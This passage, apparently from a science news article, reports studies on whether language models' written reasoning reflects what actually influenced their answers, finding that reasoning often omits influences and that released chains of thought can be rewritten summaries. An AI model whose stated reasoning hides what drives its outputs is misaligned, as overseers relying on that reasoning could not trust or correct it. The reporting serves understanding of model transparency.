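How much written reasoning helps a model depends on the task. It helps a lot in tasks with many steps, such as tracing a path or keeping the running total in Sinha and colleagues' test. In forecasting, Sarfati and colleagues found that reasoning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For 67% of questions, the answer the model reached most often with reasoning was the same as its answer without reasoning.

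They also tested whether the written reasoning of their 8-billion-parameter model showed what had influenced its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. When they added a misleading article instead, the model usually adopted its claim and cited it. It adopted the claim without citing it for only 2.5% of questions. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence that a model used some information than that it didn't. If a model names the puzzle behind a page of random strings, it has almost certainly recognised it, but it may also use facts it doesn't mention.

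Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that earlier critical results, such as Apple's puzzle study, came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. He also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and pointed to the chain of thought that the company released with its proof on the unit distance problem, but that text was a rewritten summary. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought private, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the strongest models.
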